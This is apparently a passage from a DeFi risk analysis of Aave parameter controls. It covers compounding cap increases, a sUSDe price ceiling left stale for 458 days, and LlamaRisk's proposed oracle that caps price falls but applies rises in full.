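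LlamaRisk says the change would not weaken any limit on the size of a step. That is true of a single step, but the steps compound. The stewards can double a cap each time, so over nine days they could raise it to 16 times its original size with a 72-hour wait and to 128 times with a 36-hour wait. Limiting each step to 41% would have kept the long-run growth the same, because two increases of 41% make one doubling. The stewards could then respond sooner to rising demand, but with a smaller first increase. With two organisations checking every change, the looser limit may be acceptable. An agent that executes alone would need the smaller step or a ceiling on the total increase.

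Keeping limits tight or switching off automation can also be dangerous. By late April, the ceiling for sUSDe, a token that earns interest in dollars, was 52% above the real exchange rate on Ethereum because nobody had updated it for 458 days. Aave counted up to 94% of the value of sUSDe collateral towards a loan. If an attacker had inflated the rate to the ceiling, each dollar of real collateral could have supported about $1.43 of debt.

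Speed limits can also differ by direction. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* proposes a system for pricing bond-like tokens that caps each fall in price but applies rises in full. A mistaken fall can cause liquidations at once, as it did with wstETH. LlamaRisk tested the pricing rule on the full history of 16 markets, with each fall capped at 0.1% of the token's value at maturity. Under that cap, a false fall of 3% would take 30 updates, which gives people time to notice it. A real fall of 3% would also take 30 updates, and Aave would overvalue the collateral it lends against until they were complete.
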